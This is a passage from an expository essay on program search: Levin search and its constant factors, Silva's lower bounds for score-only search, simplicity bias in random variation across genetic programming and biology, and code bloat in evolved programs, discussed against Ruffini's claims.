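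After the training, the search found a general solution when it reached three disks, about three days into the whole experiment. All 60 tasks took about four days on an ordinary computer of the time, and the search tested 94 billion program beginnings. The solution has ten instructions. The first three make the instructions of the earlier five-instruction program more probable, and the other seven solve the task.

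Without that program, the seven working instructions had a probability of 4.5 × 10^−14. The full ten have a probability of 9.3 × 10^−11, about 2,000 times higher, so the longer program was much easier to find. Schmidhuber estimates that this made the search about 1,000 times faster, so it took a few days instead of several years. The seven instructions also include an unnecessary copying step in every call.

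### The language decides what is short

One objection is that "short" depends on the language. The invariance theorem says that the lengths of the shortest programs for a string in two universal languages differ by at most a constant c. This constant matters little when measuring the complexity of long strings, but search time grows exponentially with program length, so c extra bits can multiply it by 2^c. If the shortest programs for a task differ by 100 bits between two reasonable languages, a search that is easy in one may be impossible in practice in the other.

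The experiments show the effect on a small scale. Piepenbrock and Brugman repeated the second network task with slightly different instructions for reading and writing weights. The shortest solution grew from eight numbers to nine, and the search tried 69,349 programs before finding one, up from 16,733. For the Towers of Hanoi, Schmidhuber calculated that if the language contained only the seven instructions the solution needs, the probability of the solution would be (1/7)^7, or about one in 800,000. With 73 equally likely instructions, it is (1/73)^7, more than ten million times smaller.

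The objection is correct, but it undermines only the idea that smallest-first search finds programs that are simple in an absolute sense. If a contrived language uses one symbol for a long, wasteful program, the search will try that program early. The guarantee still holds for any given language, and a person who knows something about the task can choose a language in which the solution is likely to be short. Koutník, Gomez and Schmidhuber chose such a language for neural networks in *Searching for Minimal Neural Networks in Fourier Space*. They replaced the general-purpose instructions of the earlier experiments with a description of the weights by frequency, which they considered more natural and often more practical.

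The method needs only probabilities, not a conventional programming language. *Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees* (2018) adapts Levin search to problems where an agent must find a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. A policy assigns a probability to every sequence, and this probability takes the place of program length, so likely sequences play the role of short programs. The bound on search time depends on the probability of the sequences that succeed.

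### How large the constant factor is

The other objection is that a bound "up to a constant factor" can hide an enormous factor. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025) bounds the running time of a universal solver by 2^ℓ(A) times that of the best specialised solver A, where ℓ(A) is the length of A in bits. The factor is constant because it doesn't depend on the size of the problem, but for a 50-bit solver it is about 10^15. Schmidhuber quotes Levin as saying "Only math nerds would consider 2^500 finite", and 2^500, or about 10^150, is the factor for a 500-bit solver.

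Schmidhuber also estimated that a computer with the mass of the sun, running at the physical limits of computation, might take at most a minute to find a further 200-bit program that runs for 10^20 steps, but would fail at 300 bits. The 1,000-bit table is well beyond any hardware, and so are most programs that people write.

The factor matters less when a problem is large compared with its solution. For the Towers of Hanoi with more than 40 disks, running the solution takes far longer than finding it. But it is unusual for a short program to do so much work.

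Hutter's algorithm, a later relative of Levin search, reduces the factor to 5, according to *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017). It searches for proofs that a program is correct and fast, and spends most of its time running the program with the best proven speed. *The New AI* points out that the proof search adds a fixed delay, which may again be huge. The algorithm is therefore still impractical, even though the large constant is now added to the running time instead of multiplying it.

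In *The Program-Enumeration Bottleneck in Average-Case Complexity Theory*, Trevisan (2010) asks whether the exponential dependence on program length can be made polynomial. There is now an argument that this is impossible in general for a search whose only information about a program is its score.

### What a search must pay if it sees only scores

The argument comes from Silva's 2026 preprint, which concerns worst cases. Silva treats a program as a fixed structure with open choices, such as which operation to use at each step or which register to read. Each choice has d options. The search starts from a program with a poor score and looks for a better one.

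The central quantity is the coupling width κ, the largest number of choices that must all change together before the score improves. If κ = 1, each useful change improves the score by itself. If κ = 5, there is a group of five choices where changing four or fewer doesn't affect the score, but some change to all five raises it.

Such a group can change completely in (d − 1)^κ ways, since each choice has d − 1 options other than its current one. Suppose m of these improve the score. The search gets no hint about which ones they are until it hits one, so in the worst case it must test on the order of

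(d − 1)^κ / m

programs. In Silva's system, each operation has 53 alternatives. With a single improving combination, a width of 2 gives 2,809 combinations and a width of 5 gives 418 million.

Silva also constructs a family of tasks where one can calculate the cost exactly. There are k choices with two options each, divided into blocks of κ. The score rises only when the next block is entirely correct. The lowest possible number of tests, averaged over random targets, is

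1 + (k/κ) × (2^κ − 1)/2.

Each block has 2^κ settings, and the search tries on average half of the 2^κ − 1 wrong ones before it finds the right one. There are k/κ blocks, and the 1 is for the final, successful test. For k = 20 this gives:

| Coupling width κ | Blocks | Expected tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 11 |
| 2 | 10 | 16 |
| 5 | 4 | 63 |
| 10 | 2 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 1 | about 524,000 |

Each of these tasks has 20 choices, and exactly one setting of them is right. The work needed to solve them differs by a factor of almost 50,000 because their scores reveal different amounts about partly correct settings. A search that improves a program step by step can benefit from a small width, but Levin search can't because it ignores partial success.

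Silva proves that when the score depends only on whether the output is completely correct, the coupling width for choosing the operations is at least the number of operations in the smallest program that works. If the score stays the same until the whole program is right, a small solution may be as hard to find as any other program of its length. This limits Ruffini's claim that a search will reach a small solution because one is available.

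Knowledge about the task can replace some of the search. Silva proves that each bit of built-in knowledge removes at most one bit of search, so it can at best halve the number of programs left to test. If the shortest program has 40 bits and 10 bits of knowledge are built in, about 2^30 candidates remain in the worst case. With no built-in knowledge, the bound is close to 2^L, where L is the length of the shortest program in bits. Levin's method has the same factor, so it is nearly optimal for this kind of search, apart from the running time of the programs.

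The trade holds only under strict conditions. The score must show only whether a program reproduces the target exactly, and only one program in the space may do so. Describing this program must take as many bits as picking one candidate out of the whole space. The knowledge must be a compact translation of the problem that preserves the score and its coupling, and apart from the choice of operations, the program must take few bits to describe. Real tasks often have many correct programs and informative scores, and the theorem doesn't apply to those that do.

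A search that reads the data instead of the score can avoid the exponential number of tests. In one of Silva's constructions, the target depends on a hidden binary number of k digits. A search by score needs about 2^k/2 tests, because every wrong guess scores zero. But a search that reads the target's first term can calculate the number from it with a few operations per digit.

Silva built a system that combines this kind of inference with ordinary search, and ran it on integer sequences and on cellular automata, which are simple rules that repeatedly update a row of cells. A program counted as a success if it was shorter than the data it reproduced and correctly predicted later terms that were not given to the search. With ten minutes for each sequence, the system succeeded on 2,383 of 3,914, or 61%. Many of the sequences are duplicates, though, and the successes cover only 606 of the 2,095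 distinct targets, or 29%.

The program that the system found for Rule 30, a chaotic automaton, is 74.5 bits long. Testing 2^74.5 programs blindly at a billion per second would take over 800,000 years, so the search must have relied mostly on the structure that Silva built into the system. Rule 30 was also one of 14 sequences that Silva used while developing the system, so it is a weaker example than a sequence that was not used in development.

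The run does not measure the exponential growth in search time. Longer programs took longer to find, but mostly because the system tries its methods in a fixed order and the methods for longer programs come later, so Silva does not use this rise to estimate how search time grows. Silva does count another pattern in the times as agreeing with the theory. The sequences came in four groups, and only six of the 3,914 ended between the slowest success in their group and the ten-minute limit. Silva argues that if search time rose gradually with program length, the successes would have spread all the way up to the limit. This is weak support, because the system's internal deadlines also affect the times, and in one group the slowest success came 13 seconds before the limit.

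Silva proves that if one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert) exist, no polynomial-time method for inferring programs from data can find all short, fast programs. In some families of targets, every target has such a program, but any given polynomial-time method will miss it for almost all of them. Most cryptographers believe that one-way functions exist. If they are right, a task can have a small, efficient solution that no practical search will find.

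## Why random changes meet simple functions first

Evolutionary search changes existing programs at random. The order in which it finds functions depends largely on redundancy, which is the number of programs that compute each function. Simple functions usually have far more programs than complex ones, so the search tends to find them first.

Random changes meet simple functions first because a simple function needs few instructions and leaves the others free to vary. In the six-instruction programs of Hu and colleagues, a function that needs two instructions leaves four spare, which can be filled in up to 200^4 = 1.6 billion ways, while a function that needs five leaves one spare, which can be filled in at most 200 ways.

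Hu and colleagues attribute the effect to fixing program length at six instructions, and expect a looser limit to have a similar but less visible effect. The limit may matter less than they suggest, as long as we compare programs of the same length. A function's share of all programs can stay the same at every length, as in the padding example. For and/or trees, the share falls as the function's complexity rises, even without a size limit.

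### A billion random programs

Hu and colleagues measured redundancy by drawing one billion six-instruction programs at random and recording which function each one computes. The sample covered 239 of the 256 functions. Almost 109 million programs, or about 11%, always output FALSE. The output register starts as FALSE, so this function needs no instructions, and one program in 64 computes it by never writing to that register.

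They estimated each function's complexity from a second set of a billion programs, each 5 to 20 instructions long. They removed the useless instructions from every program and recorded the shortest program left for each function. The table shows some of the results. Each number in the second column is a function's eight outputs read as a binary number.

| Function | Number | Instructions needed | Programs in the sample of a billion |
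|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 15 | 1 | 47 million |
| NOT R1 | 240 | 1 | 46 million |
| R1 AND NOT R3 | 10 | 2 | 7.1 million |
| R1 OR (R2 AND R3) | 31 | 2 | 1.4 million |
| (R1 OR R2) AND (R2 NAND R3) | 46 | 3 | 46,000 |
| (R1 XOR R2) AND R3 | 20 | 4 | 3,130 |
| R1 XOR (R2 AND R3) | 30 | 4 | 772 |

NOT R1 is about 60,000 times as common as function 30, which needs three more instructions, so each extra instruction makes a function about 39 times rarer. This factor is smaller than the 200 we get from counting spare instructions, partly because there are usually more ways to write a function that needs more instructions. Functions of equal complexity can also differ a lot in how common they are. Function 27 needs four instructions, like function 30, but is about 16 times as common.

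In a follow-up chapter, *How the Combinatorics of Neutral Spaces Leads Genetic Programming to Discover Simple Solutions*, Banzhaf, Hu and Ochoa explain the whole exponential fall by counting useless instructions. This is plausible, but part of the correlation then follows from the definitions, because complexity here is the smallest effective length and so a function with low complexity has spare instructions. The experiment confirms that the counting works in this language, but it is weaker evidence about simplicity in any broader sense.

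The estimates are also less reliable for rare functions, because a random sample may not include their shortest programs. For function 22, "exactly two inputs are true", the estimate is eight instructions, and no program in the first sample computes it. But at least one of the searches described next passed through a six-instruction program for it, so the true minimum is six or less.

### What a search meets on the way

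Changing one part of one instruction often leaves the function a program computes unchanged. When Hu and colleagues tried such changes on a million random programs, 73.8% of the changes were neutral in this way. A search that accepts neutral changes can therefore keep altering a program without lowering its score, until a change improves the score.

They tested this with walks of 2,000 steps that accepted only neutral changes and improvements. The targets were function 240 (easy), function 20 (medium) and function 30 (hard). For each target, they ran 100 walks from random programs and 100 from programs that got all eight outputs wrong. The walks reached the easy target most often and the hard one least often.

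Many walks towards functions 20 and 30 ended at a function with one wrong output. Walks towards function 30 mostly went through functions 14 and 31, which need two instructions each and appear 1.3 and 1.4 million times in the sample. Few walks visited functions 26, 28, 62 and 94, which are just as close to the target but need four instructions each and appear at most 2,900 times. Walks from function 221 to function 20 often stopped at constant FALSE, which ignores all the inputs but gets six of the eight outputs right.

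Hu and colleagues call simple functions stepping stones, but walks can also get stuck at them. For example, a walk that stops at function 14 after 2,000 steps has found a simple function that is slightly wrong. Functions that many walks pass through and functions where walks get stuck both have high visit counts, so the count doesn't distinguish them.

The score still matters a great deal. Redundancy influences the route, but a search with an informative score can still end at a rare function. Random drawing would take about 320,000 tries on average to find function 20. In a preliminary run, two of three 50-step walks reached it from programs with every output wrong. This is far quicker than random drawing, even though each step may have involved several rejected changes, but three walks are too few to estimate a success rate.

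### A general limit on complex outputs

All of this comes from one small language. *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs* (Dingle, Camargo and Louis, 2018) derives a more general limit on how probable a complex output can be. The input might be a program and the output its function, or the input a genetic sequence and the output the shape of the molecule it encodes.

The idea comes from an older result about universal languages. *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution* (Johnston, Dingle and colleagues, 2022) illustrates it with monkeys at typewriters. If a typewriter has M keys, a monkey types a given string of 1,000 digits with probability 1/M^1,000. But if a computer runs whatever the monkey types, the 21-character program `print "01" 500 times;` outputs 1,000 digits of 0101..., and the monkey types that program with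 probability 1/M^21. Levin proved in 1974 that a universal machine given random input outputs x with probability 2^(−K(x)), up to a constant factor, where K(x) is the Kolmogorov complexity of x.

Most systems of practical interest are not universal. For these, Dingle and colleagues could prove only an upper limit:

1. Take the rules f that turn inputs into outputs, and the size n of the inputs. Run every input and list each output x with its probability P(x). A short program can do this, however long the list gets.
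2. Give every output on the list a code word, with shorter code words for more probable outputs. A standard coding method needs about 1 + log2(1/P(x)) bits, so an output with probability 1/1,024 gets 11 bits.
3. Anyone who knows f and n can now recover x from its code word. The shortest description of x, given f and n, is therefore at most log2(1/P(x)) bits plus a constant.
4. Rearranging this gives P(x) ≤ 2^(−K(x|f,n) + constant), where K(x|f,n) is the length of that shortest description.

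In other words, any output with a high probability also has a short description, so a complex output can't be common.

The next step is an approximation. If the rules are themselves simple, knowing them hardly shortens the description of a complex output, and we can replace K(x|f,n) with K(x). Since K(x) is not computable, Dingle and colleagues estimate it by compressing the output, and write the limit as

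P(x) ≤ 2^(−aK(x) − b),

where a and b depend on the system but not on x. They estimate a as the logarithm (base 2) of the number of outputs divided by the largest complexity, and take b as 0 if there is no data to fit it.

The conditions require simple, nonlinear rules, many more inputs than outputs, and a large number of outputs. They also exclude systems that often produce outputs like the digits of π, which a short program can generate but a compression algorithm cannot shorten.

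The approximation held up well in several unrelated systems: a model of the daily biological clock, a model of financial trading, a set of rules for drawing plants, and the folding of RNA, a molecule similar to DNA. For RNA sequences of 55 letters, fewer than 0.1% of the possible folded structures account for half of all sequences, and those structures tend to be simple.

They also built a system that breaks the condition that the rules be simple. It multiplies a string of 32 bits by a 32 × 32 matrix of random 1s and −1s, then turns each result into a 0 or a 1. Some outputs were far more common than others, but the common ones were no simpler than the rest. When they built the matrix by repeatedly shifting one row, the common outputs were simple only if the row was very simple. Complexity hidden in the rules can make a complex output common, just as it can in a contrived programming language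 that has a single symbol for a long program.

How common simple patterns are also depends on how the inputs are chosen. *Exploring Simplicity Bias in 1D Dynamical Systems* (Dingle, Alaskandarani and colleagues, 2024) studied the logistic map, which repeatedly replaces a number x with μx(1 − x), and recorded whether x was above or below one half at each of 25 steps. When μ was drawn at random between 0 and 4, simple patterns were much more common and the limit fitted well. When μ was fixed at 4, where the map is chaotic, all patterns were about equally common. Two similar systems, the Bernoulli map and the tent map, showed no simplicity bias.

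The general limit accounts for only a small part of the steep fall in the table, although Hu and colleagues cite it. An 8-bit number can name any of the 256 functions, so none has a complexity above 8 bits plus a constant once the language is given. Dingle and colleagues note that their limit falls no lower than about one divided by the number of outputs, which is 0.4% here. Function 30 is about 5,000 times rarer than that. Counting spare instructions explains most of the fall.

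*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) applies the same limit to neural networks.

### Simple outputs that are rare

A simple output can still be rare, because an upper limit on its probability does not set a minimum. On a universal machine, a simple output is common because a random input can start with the shortest program for it. A more restricted system may have no short way to produce that output, just as ten-bit parity takes a much longer program in a language without loops or XOR.

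Alaskandarani and Dingle (2022), in *Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications*, found simple but rare outputs in nearly every system they examined. In four systems, they tested the guess that the simpler of two outputs is the more common one. The guess was right 78% to 82% of the time when the outputs came from random inputs, and 63% to 80% of the time when pairs were picked evenly from the list of outputs. Blind guessing would be right 50% of the time. The 63% is from the only system they sampled thoroughly, and they expect the other figures for evenly picked pairs to be somewhat too high.

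The lower accuracy matters less for a random search than it seems, because such a search finds outputs in proportion to their probability. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* shows that outputs with probabilities far below the limit come from unusually simple inputs. Since most inputs are complex, these outputs can't have a large total probability. But if the task requires one of them, its simplicity won't make it easy to find.

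Each complex output may be much rarer than a simple one, but there can be so many more complex outputs that a random input still usually produces one.

Another limitation is that evolutionary search starts from an existing program and does not draw from all programs. *Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity* (2025) extends the approach to changes from one output to another, using the amount of information needed to describe the new output given the old one. A complex function may be easy to reach from a very similar complex function, which is an exception to the idea that random changes lead to simple functions.

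### Evidence from biology

Living things evolve by random changes to genes, so biology offers a test on a much larger scale. Genes correspond to the program, and the shape or behavior they produce corresponds to the function.

Johnston and colleagues first looked at 34,287 known protein complexes, structures that form when several proteins bind together. They measured complexity by the number of different binding surfaces a structure needs. Among complexes of six proteins, the common ones are simple and highly symmetric. Symmetric complexes may be common because they work better, so these data alone can't show that random variation is responsible.

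Their simulation separates the two explanations. Its genes describe square tiles that stick together to form shapes. Selection favored shapes made of 16 tiles. Of the 13,079,255 such shapes, only 17 look the same after a quarter turn, but these 17 made up about 30% of the shapes that took over the simulated populations. Since all 16-tile shapes were equally fit, the symmetry must have come from the supply of variation. The shapes' frequencies also closely matched those from drawing genes at random.

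Natural RNA gives a similar result. Sequences of 30 letters can fold into about 3 million structures, of which a database of natural RNA contains 17,603. A structure's frequency in the database correlates with its frequency among random sequences (0.71). For sequences of 100 letters, with structures grouped into broad shapes, the correlation is 0.92. Martin, Camargo and Louis (2024) mention in *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* that sequences of 126 letters have about 10^12 possible broad shapes, and that all 68 found in a database of functional RNA are among the 96 that random sequences produce most often.

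Selection still matters, because a random sequence would probably do nothing useful. But the natural molecules function with the shapes that random sequences produce most often. *Phenotype Bias Determines How Natural RNA Structures Occupy the Morphospace* argues that if evolution ran again, the same range of RNA shapes would appear. The number of digits on a vertebrate limb might be different, since it may be a historical accident.

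In the third example, Johnston and colleagues randomly varied the parameters of a model of how yeast cells divide, which has 60 equations and 156 parameters. Simple curves of one key protein complex's concentration over time were exponentially more common than complicated ones. The curve of normal yeast was both the simplest and the most common they found. They suggest that random variation played a key role in the origin of this curve, but it is only one curve in one model, and natural selection could also have favored it because it works.

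They also say their argument may not apply when many genes affect a trait and each contributes a little. Variation may then be about equally likely in every direction, and selection can draw on plenty of existing variation.

### When a common variant beats a better one

Selection can act only on variants that have already appeared. Suppose one improvement appears every 100 generations and a better one every 100,000. The first will usually have many chances to spread before the second appears.

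*Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* (2026), a review, describes 2014 simulations in which Schaper and Louis evolved RNA of 12 letters from a starting structure with two fitter alternatives, one common and one rare. The common one could take over even when the rare one was fitter and mutations could reach it. An earlier thesis, *On the significance of neutral spaces in adaptive evolution* (Schaper, 2012), derived how slowly a population may discover new variants. If all variants are equally common, the number discovered grows in proportion to search time. If a few variants are much more common than the rest, the number may grow only as the logarithm of search time, because most changes keep producing those few.

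Martin and colleagues tested the same effect on biomorphs, branching line drawings that Richard Dawkins invented to show the power of selection. Nine whole-number genes determine each drawing. The first eight set the directions and lengths of lines, and the ninth sets the number of branching stages. Martin and colleagues went through all 46,118,408 combinations of genes within a certain range and found about 9.8 million different drawings. About 9 million of these come from two combinations each, while some simple drawings come from around 100,000.

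The mechanism is the same as with spare instructions. If there is only one stage, the drawing is a single line that depends on one of the first eight genes, so the other seven can take any of 7^7 = 823,543 combinations without changing the drawing. This explains only part of the bias, because simple drawings were still more common when Martin and colleagues fixed the number of stages at eight. One reason is that overlapping lines can form the same vertical line in many ways.

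In simulated populations where two drawings were fitter than the starting one, the more common drawing took over first for a range of fitness values, even though the other was fitter.

That result holds only for a range of values. *Entropic contribution to phenotype fitness* (2023) analyzes a population that can settle on either of two variants, where one reproduces faster and the other has more genetic sequences that produce it. This redundancy acts like an addition to fitness, but the population switches to the faster-reproducing variant once that variant's advantage passes a transition point.

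Selection can produce complex drawings even when they are rare. Dawkins chose which biomorphs to breed from by eye, and most of those in his book are both complex and rare. Martin and colleagues point out that if all the drawings of interest are about equally rare, redundancy does not favor any of them. By the same reasoning, a search could find a complex function despite the bias if each step towards it raises the score. Redundancy matters most when the steps do not raise the score.

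Selection can also favor simplicity by itself. Dingle (2022) points out in *Optima and Simplicity in Nature* that "the highest-scoring item in this set" describes the best candidate. If both the set and the scoring rule have short descriptions, so does the best candidate. For example, the string of n bits with the most 1s is n 1s. The argument fails when the scoring rule is complex, as it is for a target table of 1,024 random answers.

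It also fails to exclude wasteful programs, because many programs can tie for the best score. Dingle ranks candidates with equal scores by their order on the list. The first program with a perfect score then has a short description, but a padded program with the same score may be trillions of places further down, and stating its place can take as many bits as the program itself. So the best function for a simple task is simple, but a program that computes it need not be short.

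### Developmental programs and useless code

Hu and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to developmental systems, in which a short program directs growth and the result becomes more complex over time. A few instructions can then produce something that would take many to write out directly. The biomorphs are a developmental system and still show the bias, which makes the warning less worrying, although they grow for at most eight stages. Johnston and colleagues consider it an open question how the bias changes when a short program has to run for a long time to produce its output.

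In ordinary genetic programming, the bias favors simple functions but does not shorten the programs that compute them. Every program in Hu and colleagues' experiment has six instructions, and NOT R1 is common because up to five of them can be useless. Ruffini is right that random variation tends to find simple solutions where they exist, partly because so many wasteful programs compute them. In Banzhaf and Bakurov's evolved formulas, the useful part was sometimes only a twentieth of the whole. Even when the search was exploring widely, its population usually reduced to a few distinct formulas, each contained in many different longer ones.

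## Why evolved programs grow longer without getting better

Genetic programming usually produces large, wasteful programs unless the experimenter limits or penalizes length. Some evolved programs have reached hundreds of millions of nodes on a task that 15 nodes can solve. This growth, called bloat, is the main counterexample to Ruffini's claim that evolving programs will never produce a large, wasteful one.

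### One generation, and where size comes in

Langdon (2017), in *Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations*, used a fairly standard setup. The task is the six-bit multiplexer. Two of the six inputs form an address from 0 to 3, and the program must output whichever of the other four inputs has that address. The programs are trees of AND, OR, NAND and NOR, and a tree's score is the number of the 64 possible inputs it gets right. Each generation has 500 trees, which produce the next generation as follows:

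1. Draw seven trees at random and take the one with the best score as the first parent, choosing at random if several tie. Draw another seven to get the second parent.
2. Pick one node at random in each parent.
3. Copy the first parent, but replace the picked node and everything below it with a copy of the subtree picked in the second parent. This step is called subtree crossover.
4. Repeat until there are 500 children, then discard the old generation.

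The score doesn't depend on program size, and crossover doesn't favor growth either. The search selects both parents the same way, so crossover is as likely to remove a subtree of a given size as to insert one.

For example, suppose every tree has three nodes, an operator with two leaves. There are nine equally likely ways to pick one node from each parent. Two of them give a child with one node, five give three nodes and two give five, so the average is still three. But if single leaves score so badly that they never become parents, the remaining trees average 25/7, or about 3.6 nodes. The next generation will have that average too, even though nobody rewarded size.

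Poli and Nicholas McPhee described this with a general equation. Let s be a tree's size, and let w be the number of times it can expect to become a parent, divided by the population's average. For a crossover that leaves size unchanged on average,

expected change in mean size = Cov(s, w).

The covariance is the average of (s − mean size) × (w − 1) over the population. In the example, w is 0 for the two single leaves and 9/7 for the other seven trees. Each single leaf contributes (−2) × (−1) = 2, each five-node tree contributes 2 × 2/7 = 4/7, and the three-node trees contribute nothing. The sum is 36/7, and dividing by nine gives 4/7, which is the growth in mean size from 3 to 25/7.

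The equation narrows down the possible causes of bloat but doesn't explain it. Under this kind of crossover, trees can keep growing only if larger trees become parents more often than smaller ones. When Langdon switched selection off, average size went up and down apparently at random. Banzhaf and Bakurov cite similar findings by Walter Tackett from 1994 that growth was proportional to the strength of selection and that there was no bloat when selection ignored the score.

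### Why larger trees become parents more often

After the first generations, a search rarely improves on its best program, and selection removes worse programs. Langdon and Poli argue that the population should then drift towards long programs, because most programs with the same score are long.

In *Quadratic Bloat in Genetic Programming*, Langdon used the shape of random trees to predict how fast evolved programs grow. A random binary tree with m internal nodes is on average about 2√(πm) levels deep, so a tree twice as deep has about four times as many nodes. In earlier experiments, depth had increased by roughly one level per generation. So if evolved trees are shaped like random ones, their size should grow with the square of the number of generations.

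He tested this on the multiplexer and on a task where a formula must match x⁴ − x² at ten points. On the formula task, nine of ten runs bloated, and three of them reached the limit of a million nodes before generation 600. Average depth increased by 2.4 levels per generation. Size grew as a power of time, and the exponent rose from about 1.0 in the early generations to 1.9 by generation 400, close to the predicted 2. For the multiplexer, the exponent reached only 1.5. In both tasks, the trees had about the same shape as random trees.

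The prediction is good, but it relies on a steady increase in depth that the explanation doesn't account for. The number of long programs can't fully explain the growth. According to the size equation, if all the trees in a population are equally good, their average size doesn't tend to increase under subtree crossover, however many long programs exist. So something must also put small trees at a disadvantage.

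Evolved programs may grow longer because useless code shields useful code from harmful crossover, an idea that Tackett credits to Andrew Singleton. If two trees have the same 100 useful nodes, but one has 200 nodes in total and the other has 1,000, a random crossover point falls in useful code half the time in the smaller tree and a tenth of the time in the larger one. Changes to useful code are usually harmful, so the larger tree has more undamaged children, and these tend to be large as well.

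Langdon's multiplexer runs give strong evidence of shielding. Much of the useless code in these trees lies below a subtree whose output is the same for every input. Such constant subtrees arise easily, for example from x AND NOT x, or from deep nesting, which loses information at each level. In a typical run, after the whole population first reached a perfect score, 99.6% of children differed from their first parent only in code below a constant subtree. About 0.4% of those children scored lower, compared with about 40% of the few children that crossover had changed elsewhere.

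But shielding depends on how the search varies its programs. Crossover changes each child in one place, regardless of its size. If the number of changes rises in proportion to size, useful code changes equally often however much useless code surrounds it. Langdon reports that Poli used this to cancel the shielding advantage, and also points out that applying the shielding argument generation after generation had led to false predictions of exponential growth.

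Banzhaf and Bakurov expected more bloat when crossover was frequent, but their trees grew larger when mutation was frequent. They suggest that mutation does more damage and so makes protection more useful. The result is weaker evidence for shielding, because a mutation that inserts a random new subtree can also change average size directly.

Terence Soule and colleagues proposed another mechanism, removal bias. In these trees, everything below a useless node is also useless, so useless code lies near the leaves. Cutting out a small subtree is therefore more likely to be harmless than cutting out a large one. But if the cut is harmless, its replacement can be any size, so harmless crossovers tend to add more code than they remove.

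Langdon found this effect, but it was small. In one run, 6,695 children scored worse than their parents, both of which had perfect scores. Of these children, 51% were smaller than their first parent, 30% were larger and 19% were the same size. The size of the first parent mattered far more. It was smaller than the population average in 90% of cases, which fits shielding better than removal bias.

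Stephen Dignum and Poli's explanation, crossover bias, works like the three-node example. Repeated crossover leaves the average size unchanged but produces many small trees and a few very large ones. If small trees can't score well, selection removes them and the average rises. Crossover then produces more small trees, and the process repeats. According to Banzhaf and Bakurov, Dignum and Poli confirmed their predicted size distribution in experiments where all programs had the same score. In Langdon's evolved populations, the predicted numbers of very small and very large trees were roughly right, but more trees than predicted had similar sizes.

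These explanations are compatible. Crossover bias explains why there are always small trees to remove, even after the average size has risen. Shielding explains why a small tree often fails even when it is large enough to hold a solution, and this seems to cause most of the growth late in Langdon's runs.

### How far the growth goes

*Faster Genetic Programming GPquick via multicore and Advanced Vector Extensions* (Langdon and Banzhaf, 2019) reports much longer experiments on a task with continuous scores. Each formula is scored by its average error in matching x⁶ − 2x⁴ + x² at 48 points. The table compares these runs with the multiplexer runs of 2017.

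| Task | Trees per generation | Length of the runs | Largest trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplexer | 500 | 5,355 generations in the first run | 1 million nodes (the limit) |
| Multiplexer | 50 | 100,000 generations | 3.6 to 115 million nodes |
| Formula | 4,000 | 2,323 to 11,750 generations | 13 to 15 million nodes (near the limit) |
| Formula | 500 | 111,582 generations in the first run | 400 million nodes (the limit) |
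| Formula | 48 | up to 1 million generations | almost 400 million nodes |

For the multiplexer, growth seems to stop eventually. In the first run with 500 trees, every tree had a perfect score for the first time in generation 312. After that, a third of the generations contained only perfect trees, 28% contained one worse tree and 18% contained two. When every tree is perfect, selection is random, so the expected change in size is zero.

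Langdon uses this to estimate the size at which growth should stop. If a tree of S nodes has C useful ones, a random crossover point hits useful code with probability C/S, so a population of N trees has N × C/S hits per generation. Once S is larger than N × C, there is less than one hit per generation, and the pressure to grow disappears. If the trees then shrink by chance, crossover starts damaging useful code again and they grow back. With 500 trees and an average of 497 useful nodes, growth should stop at around 250,000 nodes.

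He tested the idea with ten runs of 50 trees each and expected the trees to settle at about 25,000 nodes. The median of the average tree size was 42,507 nodes. The limit was very rough, since individual trees reached millions of nodes before sizes collapsed again. He also had to assume how much useful code there was, because only two of the ten runs solved the task. Even if the estimate is right, it gives little support to Ruffini, because the fraction of useful nodes at the limit is only one over the population size, or one in 500 for a population of 500.

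On the formula task, the trees mostly kept growing. The score there is an average error, which can always fall a little further, whereas a multiplexer score can take only 65 values. Langdon and Banzhaf still saw improvements after thousands of generations. With 4,000 trees, at least two always scored worse than the best.

Very few worse trees are enough to keep growth going. In the first run with 500 trees, the last improvement came 2,819 generations before the end. From then on, each generation had only 0.38 worse trees on average, yet average size doubled. By the size equation, this would happen if those trees were about a third smaller than average.

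With 48 trees, seven of eleven runs ended because the computer ran out of memory. Small trees lasted in one run, where over 90% of the population had five nodes. One of the earlier runs on x⁴ − x² got stuck in a similar way on a three-node tree found in generation 7. Neither run solved its task, and the trees stayed small because the populations could not escape from a simple but wrong answer.

### How much of a large tree matters

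The useful part of a bloated tree can be tiny. In one of Langdon's multiplexer runs, 111 of the 15,495 nodes in a perfect tree from generation 400 affected the output. In a tree from generation 500, 141 of the 16,831 nodes did. By generation 4,000, tree sizes ranged from 843 to 328,723 nodes, but all the useful code in the population fitted into the same 721 positions near the root. Almost all the trees had 82 useful nodes in common.

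Even those 111 nodes are more than the task needs. The tree

(a NAND y) NAND ((a NAND a) NAND x)

outputs y if a is true and x if a is false, and it has nine nodes. Replacing x and y with two more trees of this kind gives the whole multiplexer in 25 nodes. Evolution therefore produced two kinds of waste, thousands of nodes that do nothing and a working core over four times as large as necessary.

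The formula task also has a small solution. Since x⁶ − 2x⁴ + x² equals (x³ − x)², the tree

(x × x × x − x) × (x × x × x − x)

is exactly right with only 15 nodes. All the runs of Langdon and Banzhaf had the operators to build it. With 4,000 trees, nine of ten runs still had average errors between 0.00003 and 0.0007 when their trees reached about 14 million nodes. Most of the runs had reduced the error by more than a thousand tiny improvements. This contradicts Ruffini's claim most directly, because a small solution was available and the search kept adding to large approximate ones.

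In one run with 48 trees, the best tree in every generation after the 19th returned 0.0769947 for every input. This constant was a poor answer, within 0.01 of the target at only four of the 48 points. The trees still grew to more than 60 million nodes, although three-node trees in other runs returned similar constants.

Banzhaf and Bakurov's evolved formulas were two to three times as long as their simplified versions. They contained less useless code, perhaps because they evolved for only 100 generations. Making them 10 to 20 times shorter required replacing subtrees with smaller ones whose outputs were similar but not identical. This lowered the population's average error but made the best formulas worse, and one of those shrank to a single node of little use. Some of the removed code had therefore been making small but useful corrections.

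Where length costs nothing, then, breeding programs for a score usually ends in large, wasteful programs, even if the functions they compute are simple.

### Preferring the shorter program

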